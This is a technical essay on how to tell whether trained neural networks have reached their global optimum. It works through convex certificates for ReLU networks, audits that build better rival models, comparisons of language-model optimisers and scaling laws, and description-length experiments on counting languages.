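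These conditions compare the benefit of adding a neuron with its cost. Let eᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ) be the error on example i. Adding a tiny neuron of size ε, whose incoming weights point in direction u, reduces the squared-error term by about ε times

gain(u) = |Σᵢ eᵢ ReLU(u · xᵢ)|

if its output weight has the right sign. The penalty rises by εβ. At a global optimum, therefore, no direction has a gain above β, and the neurons already in the network have a gain of exactly β. Finding the largest gain within one pattern is an easy convex problem, so the test only has to solve one such problem per pattern and sign.

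Take the points −1, 0 and 1 again, with targets 1, 0 and 1 and β = 0.1. With the penalty, the constant network at the bad local minimum outputs 0.633 instead of 2/3, and its objective is 0.398. A network with three neurons that computes 0.8 ReLU(x) + 0.8 ReLU(−x) + 0.1 has an objective of 0.185. The largest gains for the two networks are:

| Points switched on | Constant network | Three-neuron network |
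|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.367 | 0.1 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.367 | 0.1 |
| −1 | 0.367 | 0.1 |
| −1 and 0 | 0.367 | 0.1 |
| all three | 0.1 | 0.1 |

All the neurons in the constant network are active on all three points, and no change within that activation pattern can improve the network. But adding a neuron with a different pattern, such as ReLU(x), would bring a gain of 0.367 for a penalty of 0.1, so the network fails the test. The three-neuron network passes for every pattern, which proves that no network of any width has a lower objective.

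Other local minima fall short of the global optimum for the same reason. Wang and colleagues proved that every stationary point is the global optimum of a smaller convex problem, which contains only the patterns that the network's neurons have at that point (points exactly on a kink are a separate case). The stationary point's optimality gap therefore comes entirely from patterns that none of those neurons has.

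The test takes time polynomial in the number of examples and neurons if the rank of the data is fixed, but exponential in the rank, because it has to visit every pattern. Passing it proves optimality whatever the network's width, but failing it proves that a network is suboptimal for its own width only if the network has at least m* neurons, and n + 1 are always enough. In the three-point example, the optimum needs all three neurons, so even the best two-neuron network fails the test, although two neurons can bring the objective down to about 0.1853.

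### Bounding the gap with duality

Duality gives a certificate that is easier to check, in the form of a lower bound on the objective. Take any list of numbers z₁, …, zₙ for which |Σᵢ zᵢ ReLU(u · xᵢ)| is at most β for every direction u of length 1. Then every network, whatever its width, satisfies

objective ≥ ½ Σᵢ yᵢ² − ½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − zᵢ)²

The errors of the three-neuron network, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1, form such a list. They give a bound of 1 − 0.815 = 0.185, which equals the network's objective, so the network is optimal. The bound also shows that the constant network has a gap of 0.213.

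A less carefully chosen list still gives a valid bound. For example, halving the three numbers lowers the bound to 0.096, which still proves that the constant network's gap is at most 0.302. Pilanci and Ergen note that duality can bound the gap of any trained network in this way, including one trained by ordinary gradient descent. Checking the condition on z for every direction is the hard part, and it again requires going through the patterns.

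Del Grande, Brune and Carioni (2026), in *A Dual Certificate Approach to Sparsity in Infinite-Width Shallow Neural Networks*, study this check for networks with infinitely many neurons. They prove that at most one direction within each pattern can reach the limit β, even when some points lie exactly on a kink. Checking a finite list of candidate directions is therefore enough, although the list can grow as n^d. Every optimal solution also has finitely many neurons as a result, so the results apply to ordinary networks that are wide enough.

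The optimum is unique if the limit is reached only in the directions of the network's own neurons and the outputs of those neurons on the training data are linearly independent. The three-neuron network meets both requirements. Under further conditions, slight noise in the targets and a small penalty leave the number of neurons unchanged and move their weights only slightly.

### Comparing ordinary training with the optimum

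Once the optimum is known, we can measure how often gradient descent finds it. Pilanci and Ergen used five points on a line, from −2 to 2, with targets 1, −1, 1, 1 and −1. They trained networks with 8, 15 and 50 neurons ten times each. With 8 neurons, runs got stuck at local minima, and more runs reached the optimum as the width increased. Six neurons are always enough for five points, so the 8-neuron runs failed because of the training, not because the network was too narrow. The convex solver took 1.2 seconds, while gradient descent took 421 seconds.

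In *Vector-output ReLU Neural Network Problems are Copositive Programs*, Sahiner, Ergen and colleagues (2020) extended the reformulation to networks with several outputs and made a similar comparison. They drew 25 random two-dimensional points, which have 50 patterns, and generated five target values per point with a random network of 100 hidden neurons. They then trained networks with 10 and 50 neurons five times each on these data, with β = 0.01.

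An algorithm found the optimum by repeatedly searching all the patterns for the neuron that best matches the remaining error and moving the solution towards it. None of the five runs with 10 neurons reached this optimum. With 50 neurons, the loss was almost the same as at the optimum.

The experiment does not establish that the narrow networks were stuck in local minima. With 25 points and five outputs, the theorem guarantees only that 126 neurons are enough to reach the optimum, so ten may be too few, however well training works.

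The reference value is also numerical, not exact. The algorithm needs a limit on the total size of the weights, and Sahiner and colleagues tuned this limit by hand, starting from the solution gradient descent found. The resulting value can be above the true optimum but not below it. The 10-neuron networks therefore did worse than a wider network could, but proving that the 50-neuron networks were nearly optimal would require a matching lower bound.

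Another of their experiments does have such a bound. They trained networks with 1,000 neurons on 60 points arranged in a spiral with three classes. They also solved a relaxation, a version of the problem with looser constraints, whose lowest value cannot be above the true optimum. The relaxation is exact for inputs with at most four dimensions. For every penalty strength they tried, its value matched both the value from the pattern search and the loss from gradient descent, so gradient descent had reached the global optimum, up to numerical error.

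### Larger data and deeper networks

The largest problem that Sahiner and colleagues solved exactly uses 3,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, each with 3,072 pixel values. They first whitened the images, which here makes them perpendicular to one another and equal in length. After whitening, any neuron that switches some images off can be replaced by one that is no larger, gives the same outputs and switches none off. They therefore needed to consider only the pattern in which no image is switched off.

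When the labels assign each image to a single class, as in CIFAR-10, a formula gives the optimal weights. Computing them took 0.018 seconds, and gradient descent on a network of 1,000 neurons reached the same objective value. This problem is much larger than the one with 25 points in the plane, but the proof requires whitened images and would not work for the originals.

In a convolutional network, each neuron receives only a small patch of the image, so the rank cannot exceed the size of the patch, which is 9 for a 3 × 3 filter on a single channel. The computation required is then polynomial in the number of patches, but with an exponent of 27. When Pilanci and Ergen solved the exact problem for 387 images, they used linear neurons. For ReLU filters, they used 195 images and a sample of the patterns.

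Ergen and Pilanci extended the approach to three-layer convolutional networks in *Implicit Convex Regularizers of CNN Architectures* (2020). *Path Regularization* (2021) covers parallel ReLU networks, which sum the outputs of several subnetworks. Kim and Pilanci report in *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* (2024) that exact convex versions also exist for transformers, and that each type of network has its own form of penalty. The method gets more complicated as networks get deeper because, as Sahiner and colleagues point out, every hidden layer needs its own patterns.

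Changing the activation function can avoid the exponential running time. In *Neural Spectrahedra and Semidefinite Lifts*, Bartan and Pilanci replace the ReLU with a degree-two polynomial. For these networks, a convex relaxation is always exact and solvable in polynomial time.

### Sampling the patterns

For larger data sets with ordinary ReLU neurons, the practical option is to solve the convex problem with a random sample of the patterns. Pilanci and Ergen did this with up to 4,000 examples of 32 features each, and the best version reached a lower objective than gradient descent with 12 neurons. Leaving out patterns can only raise the minimum, so the result does not prove global optimality. But if it has a lower objective than the trained network and uses no more neurons, it shows that the trained network is not globally optimal.

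Kim and Pilanci worked out how much sampling can cost. They assume that the inputs are independent, normally distributed random numbers and that the number of examples is a fixed multiple of the number of dimensions. If p is the true optimum and p̃ is the optimum with sampled patterns, then with high probability

p ≤ p̃ ≤ C √(log 2n) · p

for some constant C. The number of patterns required is of the order of log n or m*, whichever is larger. In their example with 300 points in ten dimensions, about 30 neurons were enough to bring the objective close to its lowest level.

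This guarantee is a weak certificate. For a million examples, the square root is about 3.8, so even if C were 1, the true optimum could be about a quarter of the value found. Kim and Pilanci proved the same bound for the points where gradient descent stops, assuming that fewer than half of the neurons' initial patterns change during training. The bound may help explain why gradient descent does reasonably well on such data, but it can't show that a particular checkpoint has a small gap.

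### Training methods that provably reach the optimum

Another approach is to train with a method that always reaches the global optimum. Akiyama (2025), in *Block Coordinate Descent for Neural Networks Provably Finds Global Minima*, proved this for a method that updates one group of variables at a time. The variables include the weights and a target output for every hidden layer on every example. Each layer is trained separately to produce its target from the previous layer's target.

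According to Yeganegi and colleagues, the theorem covers fully connected networks trained on squared error, with hidden layers of equal width. The slope of the activation function must stay above some fixed positive number. An ordinary ReLU does not qualify because its slope is zero for negative inputs, but a leaky ReLU does because it keeps a small positive slope there.

The condition on the data is more restrictive, because no training input may be a weighted sum of the others. There therefore cannot be more examples than input features. A linear model could already fit such data exactly, so a training error of zero would be enough to prove global optimality. The theorem adds a guarantee, before training starts, that this method will reach zero error. Yeganegi and colleagues point out that such a guarantee does not apply to a checkpoint from another method or to a problem outside the theorem's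 conditions.

### Optimal on the sample, but not necessarily as intended

Each convex certificate applies only to one regularised objective on one set of examples. Changing the penalty changes the optimum. In the three-point example, the optimal network computes 0.8|x| + 0.1 when β is 0.1, but 0.6|x| + 0.2 when β is 0.2. Each network is provably a global optimum of its own objective, but neither fits the targets exactly.

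The proof also uses no information about inputs outside the sample, so the certificate is the same whether the developers wanted |x| or x², which both match the targets at −1, 0 and 1. At x = 10, the certified network for β = 0.1 outputs 8.1, whereas |x| is 10 and x² is 100.

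## Testing a trained network by trying to build a better one

For most networks, nobody can prove optimality as they can for small convex problems, but one can still look for a witness, a model of the same kind with a lower loss. Yeganegi and colleagues turned this search into an audit of saved checkpoints. The auditors choose in advance a set of procedures, called challenges, for building a better version of the network. As before, finding a model with loss B proves that the checkpoint's gap, J − J*, is at least J − B.

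The auditors fix the architecture, data, objective, numerical precision and state of the normalisation layers in advance. Every challenge must deliver a complete model, which the auditors run from the original input and score on the same objective. Many challenges involve training part of the network on an easier intermediate goal, but the auditors ignore the score on that goal.

### How to build a rival

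The simplest challenge is to refit the last layer. The auditors freeze all the earlier layers and record their outputs for each example. If the last layer is linear and the loss is squared error, finding its best weights is ordinary linear regression, which has an exact solution. Any improvement shows that the earlier layers supplied useful information that the last layer was not using.

A challenge can also refit one block in the middle of the network on the full objective while the other parameters stay fixed.

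A more elaborate method rebuilds the network in segments. The auditors store the signals that pass between layers at a few points, called waypoints. They reset or disturb the weights of a segment and train it to turn the stored signal at its start into the stored signal at its end. Small errors can grow when the auditors join the rebuilt segments. If an early segment is off by 0.01 and each of the next three can double a difference in its input, the final error can reach 0.08. To limit this, the auditors can train each segment on the actual output of the rebuilt segment before it. They can also join the segments, unfreeze all the weights and continue ordinary training. Restarting from new random weights or training for longer can also produce rival networks.

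Rebuilding in segments can help because it avoids multiplying several small weights together, which makes the loss almost flat near zero, as in the three-weight linear network described earlier. Yeganegi and colleagues prove how slow training can be for a chain of K weights with loss ½(w₁w₂…w_K − 1)². With ten weights that all start at 0.1, gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 needs more than 12 million steps to double them. If each weight has its own target of 1, a single step per weight brings the loss to zero. This example favours rebuilding in segments because the intermediate targets already contain the answer.

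### The four verdicts

The audit compares the checkpoint's loss with the loss of a fixed reference model and with the lowest loss that any challenge has achieved so far. There are four possible verdicts:

- **Red:** the reference model beats the checkpoint.
- **Yellow:** the checkpoint matches or beats the reference model, but a challenge has produced something better.
- **Green:** every required challenge finished, and no rival beats the checkpoint by more than a stated tolerance.
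- **Inconclusive:** at least one required challenge did not finish properly.

A Red or Yellow verdict comes with a better model, which anyone can run to confirm the result. A Green verdict has no such evidence and covers only the challenges on the list, so the auditors can follow it with stronger ones. If one of these produces a better model, they can continue the original training to see whether it reaches the lower loss, or adopt the new model and audit that instead.

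### When passing limits the gap

A checkpoint can pass because it is good or because the challenges are weak. Suppose a network makes errors on two examples, and the only challenge can change its output on the first but not the second. Once the first error is zero, the network passes, however large the second error is. To draw a conclusion about the gap, the auditors must also show that the challenges together can reduce every kind of error the network might be making. Yeganegi and colleagues call this coverage.

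For squared error, coverage gives a simple bound. Suppose that, whatever the pattern of errors, at least one challenge is certain to remove a fraction c of the loss. If the best challenge lowers the loss by I, then I is at least cJ, and so

J − J* ≤ J ≤ I/c

If c = 0.1 and no challenge can improve a checkpoint by more than 0.001, the checkpoint's gap is at most 0.01. The auditors can calculate a valid c from the gradients of the network's outputs. This c is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix much like H in the convergence theorems for wide networks, but the auditors compute the matrix at the checkpoint and use only the blocks that the challenges change.

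In that inequality, I/c can never be lower than the checkpoint's loss J, which is already an upper limit on the gap because squared error cannot be negative. This version of the bound therefore confirms that the challenges are strong enough for a pass to be informative, but it adds no information about the gap beyond what the loss provides.

A refinement can do better when the lowest possible loss is above zero. If the challenges cannot affect the errors that remain at the optimum, then I/c bounds J − J* directly. Yeganegi and colleagues tried this on the last layer of a small network for handwritten digits, where linear regression gives the exact optimum, 0.0262. With twelve challenges designed for good coverage, the bound was at most about six times the true gap. With eight challenges that divided up the layer's weights, it was roughly 21,000 times the true gap. Both sets used the same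 network and data, so the usefulness of a pass depended almost entirely on the choice of challenges.

### Endless progress towards the wrong point

Yeganegi and colleagues also construct a case in which a network keeps meeting the targets of an exact challenge but never gets near the global optimum. The network has two ReLU neurons and four inputs, and each neuron has a separate weight for each input. The targets are 1, 1, 1 and 2. The first neuron starts with outputs of about 2.73, 0.13 and 0.13 on the first three inputs and is inactive on the fourth. The second neuron is inactive on all four. The loss, half the mean squared error, starts at 1.06. It would be zero if the first neuron fit the first three targets and the second fit the fourth.

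Training adjusts the neurons' incoming weights in very small steps. No gradient reaches the second neuron or the first neuron's weight for the fourth input, so the network's output for that input stays at zero. Training can fit the other three inputs perfectly, but the loss cannot fall below 2²/8 = 0.5.

The challenge refits the last layer exactly and uses the resulting loss as the target for training. The first refit, done at the start, gives a target of 0.725. Once training reaches it, a new refit gives 0.641, and repeating the process gives 0.602 and then 0.580. Each target is the lowest loss the last layer can achieve when the auditors compute it, but the sequence never ends, and the targets approach 0.5 rather than zero.

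Once the loss reaches 0.5125, an exact refit of the last layer improves it by only 0.0004. An audit with any ordinary tolerance would return Green even though the gap is 0.5125. Refitting the last layer cannot close this gap because neither neuron responds to the fourth input. A challenge that resets the second neuron could expose the problem, as could the convex test described earlier, which tries neurons with activation patterns that the network lacks.

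### An image network with a known optimum

To see how tight the bounds are in a realistic network, Yeganegi and colleagues needed a network with a known optimum. They used distillation, which trains a student network to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. Both were versions of the image classifier ResNet-18 with adjustable gates on its channels. The student could represent the teacher exactly, so the lowest possible loss was zero. The audit used 24 images with ten outputs each, so the student had 240 numbers to match.

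At five checkpoints, they ran eight challenges, each of which took a gradient step on a different block of gates. Together the challenges could affect errors in all 240 output directions, though some only very weakly. After 40 passes through the training data, the best challenge lowered the loss by 0.635. The guaranteed fraction c was 0.0000341, so the bound on the gap was about 18,600, while the true gap was 2.96. Across the five checkpoints, this worst-case bound was between 480 and 6,449 times too high.

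They then replaced the worst case with the student's actual errors. At the same checkpoint, the challenges were certain to remove a fraction 0.109 of that loss, which gives a bound of 0.635/0.109, or about 5.8. Across all five checkpoints, this method's bounds were 1.74 to 3.02 times the true gap.

This is good evidence that the calculation works in a deep, nonlinear network. It is weaker evidence that an audit could discover an unknown gap, because when the optimum is zero, the gap equals the student's loss, which is known without an audit. The method is also far from being applicable to language models. These squared-error bounds do not apply to their usual loss, cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token. Language models also have tens of thousands of outputs for every token, while this experiment had 240 in total.

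### An audit of low-precision networks

In the other large experiment, Yeganegi and colleagues trained a network to remove noise from images, using 4,096 image patches and training it three times at each of five levels of numerical precision. Storing a network's numbers in fewer bits saves memory but makes the network harder to train. The required challenges were an exact refit of the output layers, a rebuilt segment followed by the same kind of refit, and ordinary training for as many batches as the rebuild had used.

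| Bits per weight / activation | Verdict | Median reduction in loss | Gain in quality on separate images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 / 32 | Green | 0.003% | 0.00 dB |
| 8 / 8 | Green | 0.003% | 0.00 dB |
| 4 / 4 | Yellow | 38.5% | 1.88 dB |
| 2 / 4 | Yellow | 10.8% | 0.80 dB |
| 1 / 2 | Red | 23.9% | 1.20 dB |

All nine low-precision networks had substantially better versions. Those versions also removed noise better from images not used in training or in the challenges, so their lower loss did not come only from fitting the audit data more closely.

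A follow-up experiment tested whether the failed networks had stopped training too early or had a different problem. The researchers compared several ways of continuing training from the same checkpoints, using five runs at each low precision. Ordinary training fixed all five networks with four-bit weights, which had stopped too early. It fixed only one of the five with two-bit weights, even when it ran for about twice as many batches, but alternating between training the last layer and training the rest of the network fixed all five. The networks with one-bit weights stayed Red under every method the researchers tried.

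The study also shows that a network can receive a Green verdict and still fail a further challenge. After the researchers replaced each checkpoint with its better rival, all 15 networks passed the required challenges. When they added one more challenge, which rebuilt a block without using waypoints, two of the three one-bit networks failed. A two-bit network had also passed before a further challenge found a loss 3.94% lower, which ordinary training then reached in three more passes through the data. The audit took 0.60 hours on one processor, slightly longer than the 0.54 hours of training.

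### A smaller language model as a witness

Comparisons between language models can provide similar evidence without a special audit. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) compares two DeepMind models that took about the same amount of computation to train. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens (words and word fragments), while Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better in all 19 categories of a standard test collection. It needed 0.667 bits per byte of text for web pages, compared with 0.691 for Gopher, and 0.548 for old books, compared with 0.656 for Gopher.

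Strictly, showing that Gopher's training missed the global optimum requires a better setting of Gopher's own parameters. There is a good argument that one exists, although Hoffmann and colleagues do not make it. Gopher and Chinchilla both have 80 layers, but Gopher is exactly twice as wide and has twice as many attention heads of the same size. Duplicating every unit in Chinchilla and halving the weights from both copies into the next layer should produce a network with Gopher's dimensions that computes the same function as Chinchilla.

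The argument has some gaps. The two models divide text into tokens slightly differently, with about 94% of their vocabulary in common, and they trained on slightly different mixtures of text. Hoffmann and colleagues also warn that Chinchilla trained on more than four times as much data, which may have included more of the test passages. But these differences are unlikely to explain the improvement, which ranges from about 3% to 16% and appears in every category. Much better settings of Gopher's parameters therefore very likely existed.

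The same paper makes it possible to estimate how much better. From more than 400 training runs, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where L is the expected loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term is the cost of having a network of limited size. The third is the cost of limited training, which makes it an estimate of the optimality gap on text in general. For Gopher it comes to about 0.25, and for Chinchilla to about 0.16. The predicted losses of the two models differ by only 0.06, so Chinchilla as a witness would reveal about a quarter of Gopher's estimated gap.

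On this estimate, Chinchilla was not close to its own best either. Its training was meant to be compute-optimal, which means balancing network size and data to reach the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the resulting rule of about 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only in this sense. The same network could do better with more training.

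Chinchilla's smaller optimality gap in loss came with large improvements in some behaviours but not in all. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad set of exam questions, against 60.0% for Gopher. On a test of resistance to common falsehoods, without any worked examples, it scored 43.6% against 29.5%. But when Hoffmann and colleagues compared 25,000 text samples from Chinchilla with samples from Gopher, they found almost no difference in toxicity.

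### Better optimisers for the same network

A more direct test is to train the same network on the same data with a different optimiser. Hoffmann and colleagues did this with smaller models and found that AdamW, a version of Adam that handles weight decay differently, reached a lower final loss than Adam, the optimiser used to train Gopher. AdamW's loss fell below Adam's only about 80% of the way through training, so an earlier comparison would have favoured Adam.

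AdamW became the standard optimiser, but newer ones have since reached lower losses on the same architecture, which shows that the models AdamW trained were not at the global optimum. One of them, Muon, treats each weight matrix as a whole and evens out the strength of the update across different directions. *IMU-1* (2026) compared the two using the same architecture, number of tokens and number of steps. The training loss was 3.250 with AdamW, 3.156 with a variant of Muon, and 3.125 when weight decay was also changed. The AdamW model's loss was therefore at least 0.125 above the lowest possible for that architecture. *Muon* (2025) found final losses 2–4% lower than with AdamW for the same amount of computation.

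Better solutions than the one training reached have also been found for larger models. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) developed Hyperball, which keeps the overall size of each weight matrix constant during training. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 159 billion tokens, and Muon with Hyperball reached a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW. Hyperball only restricts the values the weights can take, so the better model is still a setting of the same network's parameters. However, the researchers chose the training settings for both runs by hand, and better settings might have narrowed the difference.

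This kind of objection is very important when choosing an optimiser. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) found that most of a reported gain from adjusting weight decay under Muon was due to a poorly tuned baseline. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared small models that started from identical weights. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 comparisons with equal data, but AdamW did better on language given equal training time, because Muon's steps took longer.

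Neither point matters for a witness. If better tuning of AdamW would have given a lower loss, the original AdamW model was not optimal. The time it takes to find a better model does not affect whether one exists.

It is still unclear how large these gaps are in the biggest models. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes conflicting results. In one study, Muon matched AdamW at large scale with 52% of the computation. In another, its advantage shrank to about 10% at 1.2 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues restored the advantage to 20–30% at that size with Hyperball. These figures measure savings in training, so converting them into a difference in loss requires a model of how the loss falls with more data.

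### Scaling laws as a check on convergence

Formulas like the one from Hoffmann and colleagues are known as scaling laws. Developers can fit a scaling law to small training runs and use it to predict the loss of a large run. If the large run's final loss is well above the prediction, something has probably gone wrong. If the loss matches the prediction, the large run may still have fallen short in the same way as the small ones.

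In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a scaling law that led developers to build very large models and train them on relatively little text. According to the law, developers with ten times as much computation should train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the law's error to the learning rate schedule. Kaplan's team had used the same long schedule for every model and estimated the results of shorter training from the losses partway through these runs. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the losses were higher than a properly scheduled short run would have reached.

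This made training on fewer than 130 billion tokens look less effective than it was, which contributed to the advice to increase model size faster than data. For one compute budget, the 2020 law recommended a model with 4.74 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues trained that model and one of their own with 2.80 billion parameters, and the smaller model did better. A large run could therefore have matched the 2020 prediction perfectly and still have wasted much of its computation.

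The choice of optimiser can hide a shortfall in the same way, because most scaling studies use only one, as *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) points out. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight* (2026) fitted separate scaling laws for AdamW, Muon and a modified Muon. The loss fell at nearly the same rate with all three, but AdamW's losses were higher throughout. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) found a similar pattern with seven optimisers. A series of AdamW runs can therefore fit its own scaling law closely even though another optimiser would have reached a lower loss for every model in the series.

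Hoffmann and colleagues interpret the constant in the scaling law above, 1.69, as the entropy of text, the part of the loss that no predictor can remove. If that interpretation were right, Gopher's gap could be at most 0.30, its predicted loss minus 1.69.

But the fitted constants are unreliable. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) obtained 1.7324 from AdamW runs and 1.8063 from Muon runs. The entropy of text does not depend on the optimiser, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. The same fits predicted that Muon would do worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but Muon with Hyperball did better at 8 billion. *Improving Neural Network Training* assumed a constant of zero because it could not distinguish zero from a positive value over its range of computation.

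Extrapolating for a single network also gives inconsistent answers. Wen and colleagues trained a model with 130 million parameters on up to 128 billion tokens and estimated that, with unlimited data, its loss would approach 3.065 using Muon with Hyperball and 3.079 using Muon with ordinary weight decay. The network has only one lowest possible loss, so if both estimates are accurate, training with ordinary weight decay would level off above it however much data was available.

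Measuring the entropy of text directly has not produced a lower limit either. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) explains that a language model's predictions can be used to compress text, and the length of the compressed text gives an upper limit on the entropy. In the mid-twentieth century, Claude Shannon's experiments with human guessers suggested that the entropy per character levels off after about 100 characters of context, but for many kinds of text, language models keep improving up to at least 10,000 characters. Better models keep lowering the upper limit, but none shows how low it can go. Even an exact value would leave some uncertainty about a particular network, since a network of limited size may be unable to predict text that well with any parameters.

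## Experiments in which the correct solution is known beforehand

For some small tasks, though not for ordinary text, researchers can write down the correct algorithm before training, and sometimes the weights that carry it out. If the trained network behaves differently, they can work out whether a wrong solution scored better on the objective or training failed to find the right one. In one well-studied task, transformers do better on new problems than the exact optimum of their training objective would.

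### A network that counts

A network can be trained on strings of n a's followed by n b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. It reads one symbol at a time and gives probabilities for the next. It cannot predict with certainty when the a's will stop, but the first b determines the rest of the string. To predict the end correctly for every n, the network has to count the a's.

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, built such a network by hand. It is an LSTM (long short-term memory), an older type of network that carries a short list of numbers, its memory, from one symbol to the next. At each step,

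new memory = f × old memory + i × g

Here g is a proposed update, and f and i are gates with values between 0 and 1. The forget gate f controls how much of the old memory is kept, and the input gate i controls how much of the update is added. Lan and colleagues chose weights that hold both gates at 1 and make g equal to +1 for an a and −1 for a b. One memory entry therefore takes the values 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 on the string aaabbb. Another gate passes this counter to the output layer only while the network is reading b's. The network predicts another b as long as the counter is positive. When the counter reaches zero, only the output layer's bias remains, which makes the network predict the end of the string.

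A gate only approaches 1 as its input grows, so the weights that feed it must be large. The hand-built network uses weights of 127, which bring the gates so close to 1 that the computer rounds them to exactly 1. If the forget gate were 0.99 instead, the network would still work on short strings but would predict the end of long ones too early. After five a's, the counter would be at 4.90 and would reach zero after about 4.8 b's, which is close enough. After 73 a's, it would be at only 52 and would reach zero after about 42 b's.

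Lan and colleagues then trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations. They varied the amount of data, the random seed, the initial weights, the penalty on the weights, the early-stopping rule and the rate of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They generated the strings randomly, adding another a and b with probability 0.7 and otherwise stopping. The network with the lowest loss on held-out strings had trained on strings with n up to 21. It was correct for every n up to 72, but at n = 73 it began to predict the end of the string one symbol too early.

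Its test accuracy, measured as the share of predictable symbols it got right rather than the share of whole strings, was 77.3% for n from 1 to 1,500. Most b's in a long string are easy to predict. The table compares this network with the hand-built one and with the best network trained without a penalty or early stopping. Each loss is the lowest the researchers found at or near that network.

| Training objective | Hand-built | Best trained | Best without early stopping |
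|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.357 |
| Cross-entropy + 0.1 × L1 | 250 | 16.7 | 18.5 |
| Cross-entropy + 0.1 × L2 | 37,200 | 42.3 | 58.0 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 | 5,870 |
| Test accuracy with cross-entropy alone | 100% | 77.3% | 65.0% |

The L1 penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and the L2 penalty is the sum of their squares. Both gave the wrong networks far better scores than the correct one.

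Cross-entropy alone barely distinguishes a network that fails on strings with 73 or more a's from the correct one, because the process produces such strings only about five times in a trillion. Errors on them add nothing to the training loss and almost nothing to the expected loss. A wrong network can even have a lower training loss than the correct one. No training string has more than 21 a's, so a network that predicts a b with certainty after the 21st a fits the sample better than the hand-built network, which correctly assigns a probability of 0.7 to another a. As with noisy data, the best fit to the sample differs from the process that generated it.

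*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) found that more data helped surprisingly little. It tested an LSTM already trained for 25,000 rounds on other artificial languages. After training on 1,000 strings of a's and b's, the LSTM predicted the end correctly up to n = 38, and with 100,000 strings it reached n = 45. In both cases it had a perfect score on the 25 most common strings, the measure used in earlier work. The original method also limited training to between 6 and 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues trained for longer on 56 artificial languages, the training loss kept falling while the loss on new strings rose, most clearly in languages with a large variety of strings.

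### Counting bits instead of the size of the weights

The only objective in the table that gives the hand-built network the best score is the description length. It comes from the minimum description length principle (MDL), which looks for the model H that minimises

|H| + |D:H|

The first term is the number of bits needed to write down the network, and the second, which amounts to cross-entropy, is the number needed to write down the data with the help of the network's predictions. To calculate the first term, Lan and colleagues write every weight as a fraction and count the bits in its numerator and denominator. The weight 127 takes about 19 bits, and 0.357, or 357/1000, takes 41. A small number with many digits, which could hold memorised details of the training strings, therefore takes more bits than a large round number.

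The hand-built weights are larger than they need to be, which exaggerates the result against L1 and L2 but does not fully explain it. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of about 18 is enough to round a gate to 1. Replacing every 127 by 18 would cut the network's score from 250 to about 44 on the L1 objective and from 37,200 to about 900 on the L2 objective, still well above the trained network's 16.7 and 42.3. However, nobody has shown that every correct counter scores worse than the trained network. Also, 0.1 was the weakest penalty strength that Lan and colleagues tried. With a much weaker penalty, cross-entropy, on which the networks barely differ, would matter more.

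The search of the loss surface is also limited. Lan and colleagues picked two random directions from each network and computed the objective at 51 × 51 points on the resulting plane, in a space of about 100 dimensions. This is enough to show that the hand-built network is not a minimum for L1 and L2, since one better neighbour proves it, but it is weak evidence that the network is a minimum for description length. Almost any network with round weights would look like a minimum in such a plot, because a small random change turns 127 into something like 126.973, which takes more bits to write. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that some other network could have a shorter description and behave worse.

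### Starting from perfect weights

If the correct network were at a minimum of the objective, training that started there would stay there. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, using recurrent networks that solve their tasks perfectly or almost perfectly. In one experiment, they started from these networks and ran gradient descent for 1,000 passes through the data with no penalty, with L1 and with L2. The networks covered three languages: strings with equal numbers of a's and b's, strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, and correctly nested parentheses.

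In all nine runs the network moved away from its starting point and its test loss rose, though sometimes only slightly. For the a's and b's, the test loss rose from 0.1% above the theoretical optimum to between 0.2% and 0.5% above it. For parentheses, it rose from 0.8% above the optimum to 1.0% with no penalty, 4.4% with L2 and 5.0% with L1. These figures alone do not show that the networks stopped counting.

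Gradient descent cannot minimise a description length, because the number of bits jumps as a weight changes. Abudy and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm, which changes networks at random, compares them and discards the worse ones. They applied it to six languages, including nested sums and a fragment of English, and put the perfect network in the starting population. When the search could also change the network's structure, minimising description length gave test losses at most 2.0% above the optimum. The worst results were 16.1% above it with L1, 21.3% with L2 and 39.4% with no penalty beyond a limit on the network's size.

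The figures also show that minimizing description length does not always select the correct solution. For strings that mix parentheses and square brackets, the search replaced a perfect network of 579 bits with one of 327 bits whose test loss was 2.0% above the optimum, which makes it flawed by the researchers' own criterion. The flawed network had the better total score, 2,457, compared with 2,701 for the original and 2,612 for a perfect network of 490 bits found when the search could change only the weights. More training data would shift the balance toward the perfect networks, because a network's bits count once while its errors add bits for every string.

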